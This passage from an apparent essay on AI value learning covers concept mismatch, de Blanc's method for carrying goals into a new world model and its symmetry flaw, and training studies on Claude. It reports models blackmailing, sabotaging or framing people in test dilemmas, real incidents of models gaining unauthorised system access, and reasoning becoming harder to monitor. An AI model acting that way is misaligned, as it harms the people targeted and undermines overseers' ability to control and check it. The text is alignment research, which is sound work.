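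A case from the 2024 paper shows more directly why concepts matter. Young children who watch someone pour juice from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one often believe there is now more juice. A child and an adult could agree that everyone should get the same amount but disagree about whether two glasses hold the same amount. A system that learned the right value but had the child's concept of quantity would still share out the juice wrongly.

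The cases are better evidence that values and concepts depend on each other than that concepts have to come first. The observer in the mazes works out both at once. Values can also help identify concepts. If Alice often says how much she likes the bakery, her trip to the restaurant is evidence that she doesn't know about the unlocked building. But a system can't hold its own concepts fixed and assume that people's values will fit them.

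### Carrying values into a new model of the world

A system might share our concepts at first and then replace them with better ones. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a room at some temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer mean anything. Defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings could avoid this, because the readings keep their form when the agent's physics changes, but an agent that cares only about a reading might tamper with the thermometer instead of warming the room.

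de Blanc proposes a way to translate the goal. Each model of the world has a finite list of states, a table of probabilities for how each action moves the agent between them, and another for what its sensors report in each state. The method looks for a map φ that turns each state of the new model into a state of the old one, or into a mixture of several. If U gives the value of each old state, a new state *s* gets the value U(φ(*s*)), averaged if φ gives a mixture.

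To choose φ, the method also uses a map ψ in the other direction. Let T be the old model's table for some action and T′ the new model's. Translating a state into the old model, applying T and translating the result back should predict the action's effect in the new model, so ψTφ should be close to T′. For the same reason, φT′ψ should be close to T. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. The method searches for the φ and ψ that minimize the total error. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so the names of the states don't affect the choice.

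In the paper's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then learns that there are five places. The best map found in ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the corresponding end of the old one, and split the middle place almost evenly between the two old places nearest to it. The right-hand end kept its value of 1 and everywhere else got 0, as most people would expect.

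de Blanc doesn't take up the case in which the old model has a symmetry, but the result follows from the method. Let σ be an automorphism of the old model, so that σ⁻¹Tσ = T for every action and the sensors report the same thing before and after the swap. Now replace φ with σφ and ψ with ψσ⁻¹. The prediction for the new model becomes

(ψσ⁻¹)T(σφ) = ψ(σ⁻¹Tσ)φ = ψTφ,

exactly as before. The predictions for the old model change only by the same relabelling, which doesn't affect their fit. The two maps therefore have the same total error, though they may give opposite instructions.

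Suppose an agent believes there are two rooms that look alike, its only action is to go through the door between them, and being in one of them is worth 1. It then learns that one of the rooms has an alcove. The method can assign the value of 1 to either room with the same error, and where the search starts determines which room gets it. If the agent remembered being in the valuable room when its model changed, that could settle which room should get the value, but the method doesn't use such memories.

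The corridor avoided the problem because its mirror image would have swapped moving left with moving right, and those actions are fixed terms, which stay the same when the model changes. If a system's old model of morality were symmetrical between good and bad, this method could transfer the value of kindness to cruelty with no loss of fit. Keeping some judgments about particular acts fixed throughout would guard against this. The method is also too slow for large models, and it needs a list of states that someone has already assigned values to, which nobody has for the internal states of a language model.

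### Training on reasons

Experiments on Claude, Anthropic's language model, bear on readings that agree in familiar cases but differ in new ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, did so in 22 per cent of trials.

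They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant always behaved well. This only reduced the rate to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the training examples also discussed the ethical reasons for its decision, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The number of examples doesn't explain the difference, since Kutasov and colleagues found a similar difference with datasets of equal size.

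One explanation is that good behaviour alone can be interpreted in too many ways. Someone who refuses to blackmail an engineer may object to coercion, or may just have recognised the kind of story in which refusing is the right answer. Knowing their reasons helps to show which. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found evidence consistent with this. They had models read documents about the values their developers intended before any training on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had read.

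The most effective examples per token were unlike the test and showed an assistant advising a user who faced a dilemma. Three million tokens of this advice lowered the rate to about 1 per cent, as did 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test. The advice worked only if it was good, so Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a detailed description of the values and behaviour the company intends. Without that step the rate was 19 per cent.

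Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. With enough of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models with better recall of the constitution also tended to behave better, so the training had done more than teach them to recite it.

Some kinds of training generalized better than others. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, while training on advice improved both. Safety training for the Claude 4 models, which consisted almost entirely of conversations, had not prepared them well for work with software tools. Adding descriptions of tools to those conversations helped, even though the model never needed to use the tools. A model can therefore behave well in text but badly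 when it acts, and more varied training can narrow the gap.

Some of what the models learned was tied to the name Claude. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude. After training on the constitution, models still gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Perhaps they had learned what a particular character values more thoroughly than they had adopted those values in every role. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's account is compatible with the gains in *Teaching Claude Why*, because those gains came from particular methods and Kutasov and colleagues accept that their tests could miss some harmful behaviour.

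### Knowing what people value and acting on it

A system can interpret human values correctly and still not follow them. In a transcript from Kutasov and colleagues, a model that is about to blackmail an engineer writes that its plan "could be considered blackmail", apparently applying the concept correctly, and then gives its goal priority. Many models with emergent misalignment likewise seem able to recognise the harm they do.

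The same thing can happen outside fiction. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and a similar one at the UK AI Security Institute, partly to weak operational security. It also names two faults in the models: a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, and motivated reasoning. The first is a failure to act on a value. Motivated reasoning is harder to classify. A model that talks itself into thinking it has permission misapplies a concept, but it does so because the mistake helps it finish the task, so a better definition of "permission" might not stop it.

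The remedy depends on whether a system has the wrong reading of human values or has the right one but doesn't act on it. In the first case, developers need data that separate the readings, such as a question about the box of letters. In the second, those data would add nothing new, and developers have to change what determines the system's actions. The advice experiment suggests that understanding values and acting on them are connected, since a model that learned to explain other people's dilemmas well also behaved better when it faced its own.

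To find out which fault a model has, developers often read what it wrote before it acted, as with the blackmail transcript. This is becoming less reliable. According to Lindsey, a recent Claude model is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers may therefore have to identify the model's concept of harm from its internal activity, without a written explanation to guide them.
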